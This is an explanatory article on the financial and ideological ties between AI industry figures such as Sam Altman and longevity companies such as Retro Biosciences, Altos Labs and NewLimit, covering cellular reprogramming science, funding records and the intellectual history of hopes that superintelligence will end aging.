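# Ties between AI industry leaders and the longevity sector

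## What the longevity sector is, and why AI leaders appear in it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the founding investor of Retro Biosciences, a startup that works on human aging. MIT Technology Review (2023) revealed that he provided all of Retro's first $180 million. Retro aims to add ten years to healthy human life, and OpenAI has built it an AI model to redesign proteins that can push adult cells back towards a younger state. OpenAI disclosed Altman's link to Retro in a note at the end of *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) and said its own research team had formed the collaboration.

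Retro is part of what people loosely call the longevity sector, the companies, investors and charities that aim to slow, stop or reverse human aging. Their funding varies widely. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion and is probably the largest bioscience startup ever, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Mitrix Bio, a company in Pleasanton, California, that Marcus describes, works with $4 million. Several of the people who pay for this research also lead or finance AI companies, and some of them expect AI to complete it. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends a good deal on whether the aim is to slow, stop or reverse aging.

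### Treating aging instead of a disease

Drug developers usually target one disease, such as heart failure, and test whether a drug helps people who have it. Even if the drug works perfectly, an 80-year-old who takes it still faces much the same odds of cancer and dementia. The longevity sector instead targets the changes in cells and tissues that are thought to make all of these diseases more likely. Researchers call the idea behind this approach the geroscience hypothesis. *Testing the Geroscience Hypothesis* (Espinoza, 2025) describes it as the claim that drugs aimed at the underlying mechanisms of aging can delay many age-related diseases and so lengthen the healthy part of life.

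Part of this is uncontroversial. The risk of cancer, dementia, diabetes and many other diseases rises with age, and even the 2026 paper *Aging is not a disease* describes aging as the most universal risk factor for disease. But a risk factor is not necessarily a cause that anyone can treat, and no drug changes how many years a person has lived. Biologists therefore need to identify processes they can measure and interfere with. The best-known attempt is the list of nine "hallmarks of aging" by Carlos López-Otín and colleagues. *Beyond hallmarks of aging* describes these hallmarks, which include damage to the genome, the shortening of telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes), the exhaustion of stem cells, and senescence, in which a cell stops dividing but does not die. If a drug slowed one of these processes in people and delayed several diseases, that would be good evidence for the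 hypothesis. Espinoza notes that trials of this kind are under way, some of them with rapamycin, a drug that doctors already use to suppress the immune system.

Most specialists accept aging as a target for treatment, but they disagree about how to define it. In the expert focus groups behind *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, 87% agreed that a treatment can target the biology of aging. One participant said the field will not agree on how to measure aging until it agrees on what the term means. Without an agreed measure, it is harder for a company to prove that its drug works.

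A deeper split is over how much medicine can change aging and whether aging is reversible. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* contrasts the hallmarks school with SENS, the program of the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, which treats aging as an engineering problem of damage and repair. Both camps reject the old idea that aging is inevitable, but they disagree on these two questions. De Grey has said that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably alive already. Most geroscientists make no such promise. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, separates the geroscience hypothesis from any search for indefinite life and sets the more modest goal of shortening the period of illness and disability at the end of life.

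That goal needs two words that people often run together. Lifespan is the number of years a person lives, and healthspan is the number of years lived in good health. Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, measured the distance between them by taking each country's life expectancy and subtracting its health-adjusted life expectancy, a figure that counts a year of illness as less than a full year. Worldwide the gap grew from 8.5 years in 2000 to 9.6 in 2019. The United States had the widest of any country, at 12.4 years. The American figures for women are the most telling: their life expectancy rose from 79.2 to 80.7 years over the period, and their healthy years did not rise at all. (The health adjustment rests on survey-based judgments of how bad each condition is, so the gap is an estimate and not a count of sick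 days.)

So medicine can lengthen life without lengthening health, and has been doing so, which is why it matters which of the two a company says it is pursuing. MIT Technology Review described Retro Biosciences' mission as adding ten years to the average human lifespan. The company's *Next Phase* (2026) describes it as adding ten years of "healthy human lifespan", a goal that is more difficult to achieve but also harder to object to.

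Treating aging has commercial appeal because everyone ages. *NewLimit* (Fushman, 2025), an essay on the website of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins about a longevity company of the same name, calls the treatment of aging an opportunity 100 times larger than any before it. This is a sales pitch based on the number of potential customers, made before anyone has a product, but it helps explain why so much money has gone into a field with so few results in people.

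### Turning a cell back

Much of the money has gone to cellular reprogramming, a technique that switches on certain genes to turn an adult cell back towards a younger or stem-cell state.

Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA. A skin cell differs from a nerve cell because different genes are active in it. Chemical marks on the DNA and the way the DNA is packed keep the unneeded genes off, which biologists call epigenetic control. Transcription factors are proteins that switch genes on and off, and the set in a given cell helps it stay the same type. In 1962 John Gurdon showed that specialization can be reversed, which biologists had long thought impossible. He put the nucleus of a tadpole's intestinal cell into a frog egg and got a working tadpole, so the nucleus still held the instructions for a whole animal.

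Gurdon had used an egg and a pipette to reprogram a cell's nucleus, and Shinya Yamanaka wanted to reprogram an intact cell. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2012), he began with genes that keep embryonic stem cells immature and put them, in various combinations, into connective-tissue cells from mice. A combination of four genes was enough to reprogram the cells. The proteins they encode are OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, now known as the Yamanaka factors, or OSKM. Reprogramming factors of this kind loosen tightly packed stretches of DNA and activate the genes of the embryonic state, while the program that made the cell a skin cell, for example, gradually weakens. The result is a pluripotent stem cell, which can grow into any cell type in the body.

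Typically fewer than 0.1% of the treated cells convert, according to OpenAI, and the process can take three weeks or more. Cells convert even less often when the donors are old or sick, like the intended patients.

Aging researchers care about reprogramming because it seems to remove signs of age along with the cell's identity. Some early evidence came from patients with progeria, a rare genetic disease that resembles very fast aging in children. When scientists reprogrammed these patients' cells, the resulting stem cells lacked the misshapen nuclei and epigenetic changes typical of the disease, according to *Partial Reprogramming Is Conserved from Insect to Mammal*. When the scientists then grew the stem cells into muscle cells, the premature aging came back, because reprogramming had not fixed the faulty gene that causes the disease.

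A cell that loses its identity can be useful in a dish but is dangerous in a living animal, for two reasons. Liver cells that have stopped being liver cells no longer do the liver's work, and a pluripotent cell in the wrong place can grow into a teratoma, a tumor containing a jumble of tissues. Both happen in mice engineered to make the four factors whenever they receive the drug doxycycline. *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which weeks of continuous exposure produced teratomas in several organs. Stopping early isn't always safe, because seven days of exposure could be enough to start tumors in the pancreas, liver and kidney that appeared two to three weeks later. In the mouse experiment reported in *Oxidative stress drives liver failure during in vivo partial reprogramming*, four days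 of continuous exposure led to rapid weight loss and early death. By the third day, the animals' liver cells were already losing their characteristic markers.

Partial reprogramming aims to rejuvenate cells without erasing their identity. Researchers activate the reprogramming factors briefly, stop before the cell loses its identity, let it recover, and repeat. In the 2016 experiment that launched the approach, Alejandro Ocampo and colleagues activated the factors for two consecutive days each week in mice with a form of progeria. The mice lived longer and did not develop teratomas. Normally aged mice given similar treatment recovered better from muscle and pancreas injuries. Other groups have since dropped MYC, the factor most clearly linked to cancer, and use the remaining three.

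Nobody yet knows how wide the gap is between a dose that does nothing and a dose that does harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cell Reprogramming*, collect mixed evidence. A single treatment that switched on three factors mainly in senescent cells prolonged the lives of naturally aged mice, with no rise in tumors. But when another team gave middle-aged mice a cocktail of seven chemicals meant to imitate the effect without added genes, the low dose made liver and kidney no younger by the team's molecular measure, and the high dose injured the kidneys. When researchers treated normal mice in cycles for seven to ten months, the estimated age of skin and kidney fell, but that of several other tissues did not. Li and colleagues add that leaving out MYC reduces the danger but does not remove it. A schedule that is safe for one organ is therefore little guide to what is safe for another, which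 is a serious obstacle to treating a whole person.

Human testing began in April 2026, when a man with glaucoma received the first injection of a three-factor therapy from Life Biosciences. The company announced the injection that June (Phelan, 2026, *First Human Receives Experimental Therapy to Reverse Cellular Aging*). David Sinclair, the Harvard geneticist who helped invent the therapy, told National Geographic that the eye was simply a great place to start; he hopes to go on to treat aging in general. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* noted in September 2026 that there was still no clinical evidence for that larger aim.

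### Where AI comes in

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general AI models. Their leaders use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. That work includes biology, so if aging is a set of problems in cell biology, a superintelligence ought to solve them sooner than people would, and perhaps solve some that people never would. This argument assumes that a shortage of good thinking holds the research back. Some of the delay may instead come from steps that better thinking cannot speed up much, such as waiting to see whether a treated mouse gets cancer.

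OpenAI made a specialized model for Retro by taking a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. Anything it achieved is evidence about specialized tools, and only indirectly about superintelligence. Longevity companies also build their own specialized tools; Altos Labs' *About* page mentions generative models of cell and organ health.

AI leaders are tied to the longevity sector through money, shared ideas, joint research and public promises. Money is the plainest tie. Altman's stake in Retro could gain value if the company does well, whatever he believes about death. Shared ideas are harder to pin down. Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging and death, has followers among both AI researchers and longevity investors, and Marcus writes of tech billionaires drawn to the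 idea of death as "a correctable software glitch". In joint research, an AI company applies its staff and models to a longevity company's problem, as OpenAI did with Retro. Public promises vary in scope. When OpenAI launched a model for life scientists in April 2026, it spoke of the 300 million people worldwide with rare diseases who are waiting for better treatments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Other promises go much further, to the end of most disease.

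One kind of tie does not imply the others. Brian Armstrong, who co-founded NewLimit, runs a cryptocurrency company, not a frontier AI lab. A researcher can hope for an end to aging without owning shares in any company. Retro draws so much attention because Sam Altman both funded it and runs OpenAI, its research partner.

There are broadly five views of these ties. Some people expect superintelligence to defeat death. AI companies tend to make a nearer-term, more medical forecast, that their models will help cure or prevent most diseases and so lengthen life. Others favor speed, reasoning that if AI will bring cures, every year of delay means the deaths of people those cures would have saved. A fourth group also wants longer lives but wants AI to go slower, for fear that advanced AI will kill most people or permanently take control from them. Critics attribute the connection to ideology, or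 to the self-interest of rich men who want to live longer and sell more AI.

They disagree about whether AI speeds up research on aging, whether faster research would make people live longer, whether AI leaders' private stakes conflict with their public duties, and how promises of cures affect the debate about the risks of AI.

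## Who in the AI industry has paid for longevity research

No other head of a frontier lab has acknowledged an investment comparable to Sam Altman's in Retro Biosciences. Most of the other AI-linked money in longevity comes from founders of technology companies that own or finance the labs, and from venture investors with shares in both fields. Altman has confirmed his investment, but the evidence for the most famous investment in the sector, Jeff Bezos's in Altos Labs, is still limited to reports that the company would not confirm.

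### Altman and Retro

Altman became interested in aging around 2015, through experiments in which scientists joined the blood systems of young and old mice and the old mice became younger in some respects. He was then running Y Combinator, a startup incubator, which in 2018 invited founders with "radical anti-aging schemes" to apply for a special biotech course. In 2020 researchers in California got a similar result without young blood, by replacing some of the plasma (the liquid part of blood) of old mice with salt water and a common blood protein. Altman called Joe Betts-LaCroix, a former part-time partner at Y Combinator, and offered to fund a company to pursue the finding, which became Retro Biosciences. Betts-LaCroix was already working on cellular reprogramming, so Altman suggested he pursue both. *Background on the Funding of Retro Biosciences*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!,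 reproduces this account from MIT Technology Review. If the account is right, Altman also suggested one of Retro's original research programs.

Betts-LaCroix founded Retro in 2021 with Sheng Ding, a chemist, and Matt Buckley, a geneticist. Prakash (2023), in *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*, dates Altman's money to the same year. When Retro came into the open in April 2022 it announced the sum but not who had paid it, and its website said only that the $180 million would keep the company going through the decade. After MIT Technology Review's *The Download* and the longer article it introduced had identified Altman in March 2023, the source was no longer a secret. He told the magazine that he had put "all my liquid net worth" into Retro and Helion Energy, a fusion company that got $375 million. About a third of the combined sum went to Retro. (Liquid wealth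 means cash and whatever a person can sell quickly. Altman also held shares in private startups, which are hard to sell, so he had not bet everything he owned.)

Altman also helps to oversee the company. According to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, Betts-LaCroix said that he and Altman make up the board. *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal* (Greenfield, 2025) lists a third member, the Italian financier Sandro Salsano, who may have joined after Betts-LaCroix spoke. Altman and Betts-LaCroix meet once a week, and Altman hears the highlights from the lab and makes suggestions. This is a much closer relationship than most investors have with a company of more than 60 people.

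Ding has said that Altman cannot pay for all of Retro's drug development. In 2023 Buckley estimated that the first $180 million would last until about 2030, but the company has since taken on large commitments. Contrary Research lists an $85 million agreement with Multiply Labs, which makes robots for manufacturing cell therapies, and a $35 million research and licensing agreement with the Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne. Paying both in full would use up two thirds of Altman's money.

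In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that Retro was raising $1 billion, and other outlets picked up the story. Greenfield's article says Retro was "in the process" of the round, with Salsano leading it and Altman providing part, although the headline implies that the company already had the money. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman reportedly backs $1B round for AI healthcare startup Retro Biosciences* (2025) attributes the information about Altman to the Financial Times' unnamed sources. Retro was also talking to venture capitalists, sovereign wealth funds and, more unusually, a large American data center that might run its AI models.

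Eleven months later Retro was still raising money and was only beginning to test its first drug in people. A reporter at STAT, a medical news outlet, obtained two slide decks that the company was showing to investors. *Sam Altman-backed longevity company seeks a $5 billion valuation* (Chen, 2025) summarizes the decks, in which Retro estimated that it would be worth $5 billion. On one slide, Retro projected that its market value could pass that of the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk and come close to that of Alphabet and Microsoft.

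On May 22, 2026, Retro Biosciences announced the "initial close" of a financing round led by a firm called 4P Capital, meaning that some investors had committed while the round stayed open to others. They valued Retro at $1.8 billion before adding their own money (its "pre-money valuation"), much less than the $5 billion in the slides. Even if the $5 billion included $1 billion of new money, Retro would have been hoping for a pre-money valuation of $4 billion, more than twice what it got.

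Retro has not said how much the round raised. Cure's tracker of longevity funding (2026) lists the amount as undisclosed and names only 4P Capital as an investor. Contrary Research noted that month that Retro had still not formally announced the $1 billion round, so the $1 billion should not be counted as money received.

No one has confirmed that Altman took part in the May round either. News reports on the round, including STAT's *Longevity startup Retro Biosciences says latest fundraising values it at $1.8 billion*, still describe Retro as a company he backs, but his 2021 investment alone would make that true. His documented total is therefore still $180 million. The size of his stake isn't public. At a valuation of $1.8 billion, a 10% stake would be worth what he paid. As the only funder of the first round, he probably owns more than 10%, so he has probably made money on paper.

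Altman's interest in living longer seems to be partly personal. Prakash writes that Altman reportedly takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people believe slows aging. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) named him among the people who had left deposits with Nectome, a company developing a way to preserve brains by a process that kills the customer. The deposits totaled a little over $200,000. Preserving a brain doesn't slow aging, and a deposit is not an investment, so his deposit is evidence of his curiosity more than of his role as a funder.

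### Calico and Altos Labs

Google started earlier than Altman and spent far more. In 2013 it set up Calico (California Life Company) with the support of its co-founder Larry Page. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns both Calico and the frontier lab Google DeepMind, so it is the clearest case of one corporation working on both advanced AI and aging. Calico had received at least $3.5 billion by January 2025, according to Contrary Research, though much of that came from its partner AbbVie, a drug company.

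Calico has produced little for patients so far. Its first drug, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in a trial in January 2025. That November, the US Food and Drug Administration gave a second drug, for an inherited kidney disease, a designation meant to speed up its development. Betts-LaCroix said in 2023 that Calico and Retro had partnered on longevity experiments in mice.

Altos Labs has said little about who funded it. In September 2021, before the company launched, MIT Technology Review confirmed that the technology investor Yuri Milner and his wife Julia had invested through a foundation. It could not confirm that Bezos had invested, but reported that people briefed by Altos had been told he was an investor. When the company launched in 2022 with $3 billion, it named neither man. Fierce Biotech's *Altos bursts out of stealth with $3B, a dream team C-suite* identified one backer, the venture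 firm Arch Venture Partners. Altos Labs' *Imagine a world where disease reversal is possible* lists Arch's co-founder Robert Nelsen as a board member. The Economist's *A $3bn bet on finding the fountain of youth* counted Milner among the founders and described Bezos's involvement as a rumor that Altos would not confirm.

Some later accounts state Bezos's investment as fact. Portside's *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science* (2026), a reprint of a Nature feature, names Milner and Bezos as sources of the $3 billion, and so does Contrary Research. In August 2026, National Geographic still wrote that part of the money "reportedly" came from Bezos. The firmer wording doesn't seem to be based on any new disclosure. Bezos may very well have invested, since so many outlets have reported it over five years, but his share of the $3 billion is unknown.

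Bezos's connection to AI is better documented. Amazon, which he founded, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and in 2025 he co-founded an AI company, Project Prometheus. Milner's connection is looser, since he invests in technology companies but does not run a frontier lab.

### NewLimit's investors

NewLimit shares more investors with the AI industry than Retro is known to, even though its most famous founder, Brian Armstrong, made his money in cryptocurrency. NewLimit raised $435 million in June 2026. Quartz (2026) put its valuation at $3.1 billion, more than triple that of a year earlier. The Information, a technology news site, reports that the company has raised over $630 million in total.

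NewLimit's announcement names most of the larger investors in the round, which Founders Fund led. Peter Thiel co-founded that firm, according to Fierce Biotech's *New heights for NewLimit as anti-aging biotech nabs $435M*. Founders Fund also backed DeepMind before Google bought it. Thrive Capital, a new investor in NewLimit, led OpenAI's funding round in 2024. Valor Equity Partners has invested in Elon Musk's xAI. Khosla Ventures, which Contrary Research lists as an earlier NewLimit backer, was one of OpenAI's first venture investors.

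Venture funds manage other people's money and spread it over dozens of companies, so a fund that owns shares in both OpenAI and NewLimit may simply be drawn to fast-growing fields. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross are stronger evidence of a tie among NewLimit's investors, because the two, who invest together, have also worked on AI. Gross co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a lab named for its goal, and in 2025 both men joined Meta's superintelligence group. NewLimit does not disclose how much either of them invested.

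Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which sells data and AI software to governments and companies. His venture firm, 8VC, has invested in Life Biosciences, the company behind the first human injection of a partial-reprogramming therapy. Life Biosciences raised $80 million in early 2026, but The Information does not report how much each investor contributed. Contrary Research also names 8VC as a backer of Altos Labs.

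### Gifts to charities

Rich people who cared about aging gave to research charities before there were longevity companies to invest in. Fight Aging! describes a shift from donating to investing over about a decade, as the science began to look more commercial.

In 2006, Peter Thiel gave millions of dollars to the Methuselah Foundation, whose stated aim is to make "90 the new 50 by 2030". In the same period, he was an early donor to the Singularity Institute, a small charity concerned with superintelligence. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. Thiel was one of the few people who funded both causes when hardly anyone took either seriously. These gifts are better evidence of his beliefs than Founders Fund's later stake in NewLimit, because a donor cannot expect a financial return.

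Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, began earlier and spent more. From the late 1990s until 2013, his Ellison Medical Foundation gave several hundred million dollars to university research on the biology of aging. Oracle now builds data centers for OpenAI, which puts Ellison near the center of the AI industry, but his foundation stopped funding aging research years before Oracle began that work.

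Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also gives to both fields, but his AI money goes to people who worry about the technology. In 2018 he gave $2.4 million in cryptocurrency to the SENS Research Foundation, a charity that Aubrey de Grey helped to found. In 2021 he gave cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Buterin wants AI development to slow down, so not everyone who supports the longevity sector has a stake in selling AI.

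Retro is a sponsor of the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, a lobbying group that led the campaign for a 2025 Montana law on licensing centers that offer experimental treatments. Contrary Research does not say how much Retro contributed.

The largest gifts from AI and technology fortunes are officially for research on disease, not aging. OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the OpenAI Foundation, pledged $25 billion in 2025 for health, cures for disease and what it calls AI resilience. That is more than eight times what Altos started with, but it is only a pledge and covers more than medicine. In 2026 the foundation announced over $100 million for Alzheimer's research and another $125 million for data projects in the life sciences. Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, has given more than $1 billion for Parkinson's research. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and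 his wife Priscilla Chan, has spent about $4 billion on basic science and other causes. It plans to spend up to $10 billion more over ten years, and in April 2026 it set aside $500 million for AI models of human cells.

Whether these gifts count as longevity funding depends partly on how they are labeled. Retro's first drug in human trials and the OpenAI Foundation's $100 million are both aimed at Alzheimer's. But Retro considers Alzheimer's a first step towards treating aging in general, and the foundation has announced no such plan. Counting all funding for age-related disease as longevity funding would make the tie to AI look many times larger than it is.

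### How the sums compare

The table lists funders with a documented or widely reported role in both fields. Where it gives the size of a whole funding round, the investor's own share is not public.

| Funder | Role in AI | Recipient | Amount | Date | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Retro Biosciences | $180 million | 2021 | Altman confirmed it to MIT Technology Review |
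| Sam Altman | As above | Retro Biosciences, later round | Unknown | 2025–26 | Press reports in January 2025 that he would join; no confirmation since |
| Alphabet, with Larry Page's support | Owner of Google DeepMind | Calico | At least $3.5 billion, including AbbVie's money | Since 2013 | Ownership is public; the total is from Contrary Research |
| Yuri Milner | Technology investor | Altos Labs | Unknown share of $3 billion | By 2021 | Confirmed by MIT Technology Review |
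| Jeff Bezos | Founder of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic; co-founder of Project Prometheus | Altos Labs | Unknown share of $3 billion | By 2021 | Reported only; Altos would not confirm it to The Economist |
| Founders Fund (Peter Thiel, co-founder) | Early investor in DeepMind | NewLimit | Unknown share of $435 million | 2026 | Announced by NewLimit |
| Thrive Capital | Investor in OpenAI | NewLimit | Unknown share of $435 million | 2026 | Announced by NewLimit |
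| Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross | Joined Meta's superintelligence group in 2025 | NewLimit | Unknown | By 2026 | Announced by NewLimit |
| Joe Lonsdale, through 8VC | Co-founder of Palantir | Life Biosciences and Altos Labs | Unknown | Not stated | The Information for the first, Contrary Research for the second |
| Peter Thiel | Early donor to the Singularity Institute | Methuselah Foundation | Millions of dollars | 2006 | Long reported, including by Prakash and Greenfield |
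| Larry Ellison | Co-founder of Oracle, which builds AI data centers | University research on aging | Several hundred million dollars | Late 1990s to 2013 | Public grants by his foundation |
| Vitalik Buterin | Donor to work on AI risk | SENS Research Foundation | $2.4 million | 2018 | Public donation |

Many of the amounts are unknown shares of larger sums, so a total would be meaningless, but the size of the whole sector gives a sense of scale. Contrary Research cites an estimate by PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment, that longevity biotech companies raised $4.8 billion between 2021 and April 2025. Altos alone accounts for $3 billion of that. Altman's $180 million is equal to a tenth of what the other companies raised. Outside AI, Saudi Arabia announced a foundation in 2022, Hevolution, that was to give $1 billion a year to research on aging, more than five times Altman's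 investment.

All of these sums are tiny compared with what AI companies plan to spend on computing. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and their partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. At that rate, Stargate would spend the equivalent of Altman's $180 million in about half a day and the sector's $4.8 billion in two weeks. Plans of this size can slip or shrink, but even a tenth of Stargate's budget would be about ten times that $4.8 billion. Longevity is therefore a sideline for the AI industry as a business, though not for Altman personally, since it took a third of the cash he put into his two biggest investments.

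The feature that Portside reprinted predicted that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would make some of their employees very rich and increase private spending on favored areas of biomedicine, including longevity. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 amid renewed concerns about AI safety.

Several of the best-known people in AI are missing from the table. Neither Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, nor Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a documented personal investment in a longevity company. Hassabis also leads Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that Greenfield mentions alongside the longevity funders, but it uses AI for drug discovery in general. Zuckerberg's documented giving is to basic science and disease research. These men may still have such holdings, since private investors rarely have to disclose what they own. For example, Retro announced Altman's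 $180 million almost a year before news reports named him as the source.

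## The idea that superintelligence will defeat death

The belief that superintelligence will end death from aging is older than any of these companies. Small groups of enthusiasts arrived at it in the 1980s and 1990s by combining two ideas that had begun separately, when few scientists took either seriously. One was that a machine smarter than people could design an even smarter one, and the other was that aging is damage that medicine could learn to repair.

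### From Good to the extropians

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, describes a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument concerned invention in general, and later writers applied it to medicine.

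The hope of living much longer is far older than the idea that superintelligence will make it possible. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with the epic of Gilgamesh and quotes Condorcet, the French Enlightenment thinker, who wondered whether the human lifespan has any fixed limit. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) brought this hope together with thinking machines. Drexler proposed molecule-sized machines that could repair the body cell by cell. Other chapters dealt with artificial intelligence and with cryonics, the practice of preserving the dead until medicine can revive them.

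Drexler's readers included the extropians, a mostly Californian movement that grew up around *Extropy*, a magazine Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. More later ran Alcor, one of the main cryonics organizations. The same few hundred people argued about cryonics, life extension and AI on the extropians' mailing list. In 1998 their online magazine published a debate on the "Singularity", the name the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had popularized for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge (1993) had predicted that it would come within thirty years and end the human era.

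Cryonics may help explain why people who wanted to live longer cared so much about AI. Cryonics customers are betting that somebody will eventually be able to repair damage that nobody can repair today, and a superintelligence is an obvious candidate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who came out of these circles, included the elimination of aging and the revival of cryonics patients in his list of technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop.

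### Kurzweil's date

Ray Kurzweil, who built early reading machines for the blind, popularized the idea that superintelligence will defeat death and predicted when it would happen. His central concept is longevity escape velocity, a phrase Aubrey de Grey coined in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

Suppose that in one year medical progress adds *g* years to a person's remaining life expectancy. Living through that year uses up about one year, so the total changes by about *g* − 1. It grows only if *g* exceeds 1, which could happen before anyone cures aging. People would still die in accidents. When an interviewer on Science Friday recalled that Kurzweil had once imagined people living forever, Kurzweil answered that this was not exactly his claim.

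In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports that he told an MIT audience in October 2025 that it would come by "roughly 2032". Both dates are approximate, so the two-year slip may mean little. He expects AI to find new drugs this decade and computer simulations to replace much of the testing in people. He expects tiny robots in the blood to take over from failing organs in the 2030s, and people to back up their minds in the 2040s. He dates the Singularity to 2045, so he expects people to start outrunning aging about thirteen years before superintelligence fully arrives.

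Life expectancy at birth for American women rose by one to one and a half months per year between 2000 and 2019, depending on the source, while escape velocity would require twelve. The comparison is rough, because life expectancy at birth is not the same as an older person's remaining years. Kurzweil argues that past rates mislead because progress is exponential, but this is less convincing given that gains have slowed in the longest-lived countries. The last century's gains were also easier to achieve, since most came from vaccines, antibiotics and lower infant mortality, as critics summarized by Ynetnews point out.

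Some skeptics, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, agree that ending death would be good. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that he sees "a few fragile and improbable victories" in history where Kurzweil sees steady progress.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a self-taught seventeen-year-old, announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" on the extropians' mailing list. The announcement, *Sites* (1996), gives the essay's interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In a later version of the essay, he wrote that he had had enough of disease, old age and a death rate of 150,000 people a day, among other things.

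Four years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and by 2005 if possible. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for it, and wrote that supporters should be ready to fight or evade attempts to regulate AI. He feared that someone would use molecular machines as weapons and wipe out humanity, and he wanted a friendly superhuman mind in place before that happened. Aging had little to do with the deadline.

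He later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, and he now wants AI development to stop, but his view of death did not change. After his younger brother died in 2004, he wrote that he wondered at the strength of atheists who accept "so terrible a darkness" without hope of changing it. *Not Very Anti-Death* (2012), a blog post that disagrees with him, quotes the passage.

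The best-known expression of the same feeling is Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon demands a daily tribute of human lives, always the old. Over the centuries people build railways to carry the victims, hire clerks to keep the lists, and come to see the dragon as part of life. The king's adviser on morality calls the shortness of life a blessing. Bostrom took much of that speech from Leon Kass, a bioethicist who opposed the pursuit of agelessness. Then a small boy says that the dragon is bad and he wants his granny back. The kingdom spends twelve years building a missile that kills the dragon, and the king weeps because they could have started sooner.

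In Bostrom's fable, the dragon represents aging, and by the end it eats 100,000 people a day. The fable's most quoted figure, about 70 deaths a minute, comes from this rate. Bostrom concludes that finding a cure for aging in 24 years instead of 25 would save more people than live in Canada.

No AI appears in the story. Human engineers build the missile, and a week before the launch the king refuses to fire early because a miss would set the project back four years, even though waiting means 700,000 more deaths. That scene is inconsistent with reading the fable as a plea for speed regardless of risk.

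Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written two years before the fable appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argued that a superintelligence could give people an indefinite lifespan, either by reversing aging or by copying their minds onto computers. He recommended building one "with great care, as soon as possible". But his reason for haste, like Yudkowsky's, was that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, above all molecular weapons. He did not work out in detail the case that delay leads to deaths until a 2026 paper.

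### The argument in five steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. Death from aging is a great harm.
2. Aging is a physical process that someone could understand and repair.
3. The repair is too complex for human scientists working unaided.
4. A superintelligence could work it out.
5. So building a superintelligence is the most direct way to end aging.

Few of its supporters hold all five in this form, and critics attack it at every step.

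### Is death bad at the end of a long life?

Yudkowsky argues for the first premise in his 2007 essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*. Nobody disputes that you should save a six-year-old lying on a railroad track, or cure a 45-year-old of a debilitating disease. Yudkowsky asks why the rule should stop applying to someone who is 95, or 150. He argues that anyone who thinks it does should be able to name the age at which saving a healthy life stops being good, and explain why it is that age. Other believers have made the point with numbers. In *Death is an Outrage*, Freitas counted the natural deaths of 2001 country by country and called them a "human holocaust".

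In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that living forever would be undesirable. His example was the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has stayed 42 for three hundred years by taking an elixir. She is bored and cold, and in the end she refuses another dose. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would face the same problem. In his view, people want to go on living because of a limited set of projects and attachments, which together make up their character. If their character stays the same, they will eventually run out of things to want. If it changes enough to keep life interesting, it is hard to see why the original person should care about the stranger who survives.

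This also answers Yudkowsky's question about the age. There doesn't have to be a single age, because people run out of reasons to live at different times. But Williams accepted that death is an evil for anyone who still has such reasons, as many people do at 85. His argument counts against living forever, but hardly against living 150 healthy years.

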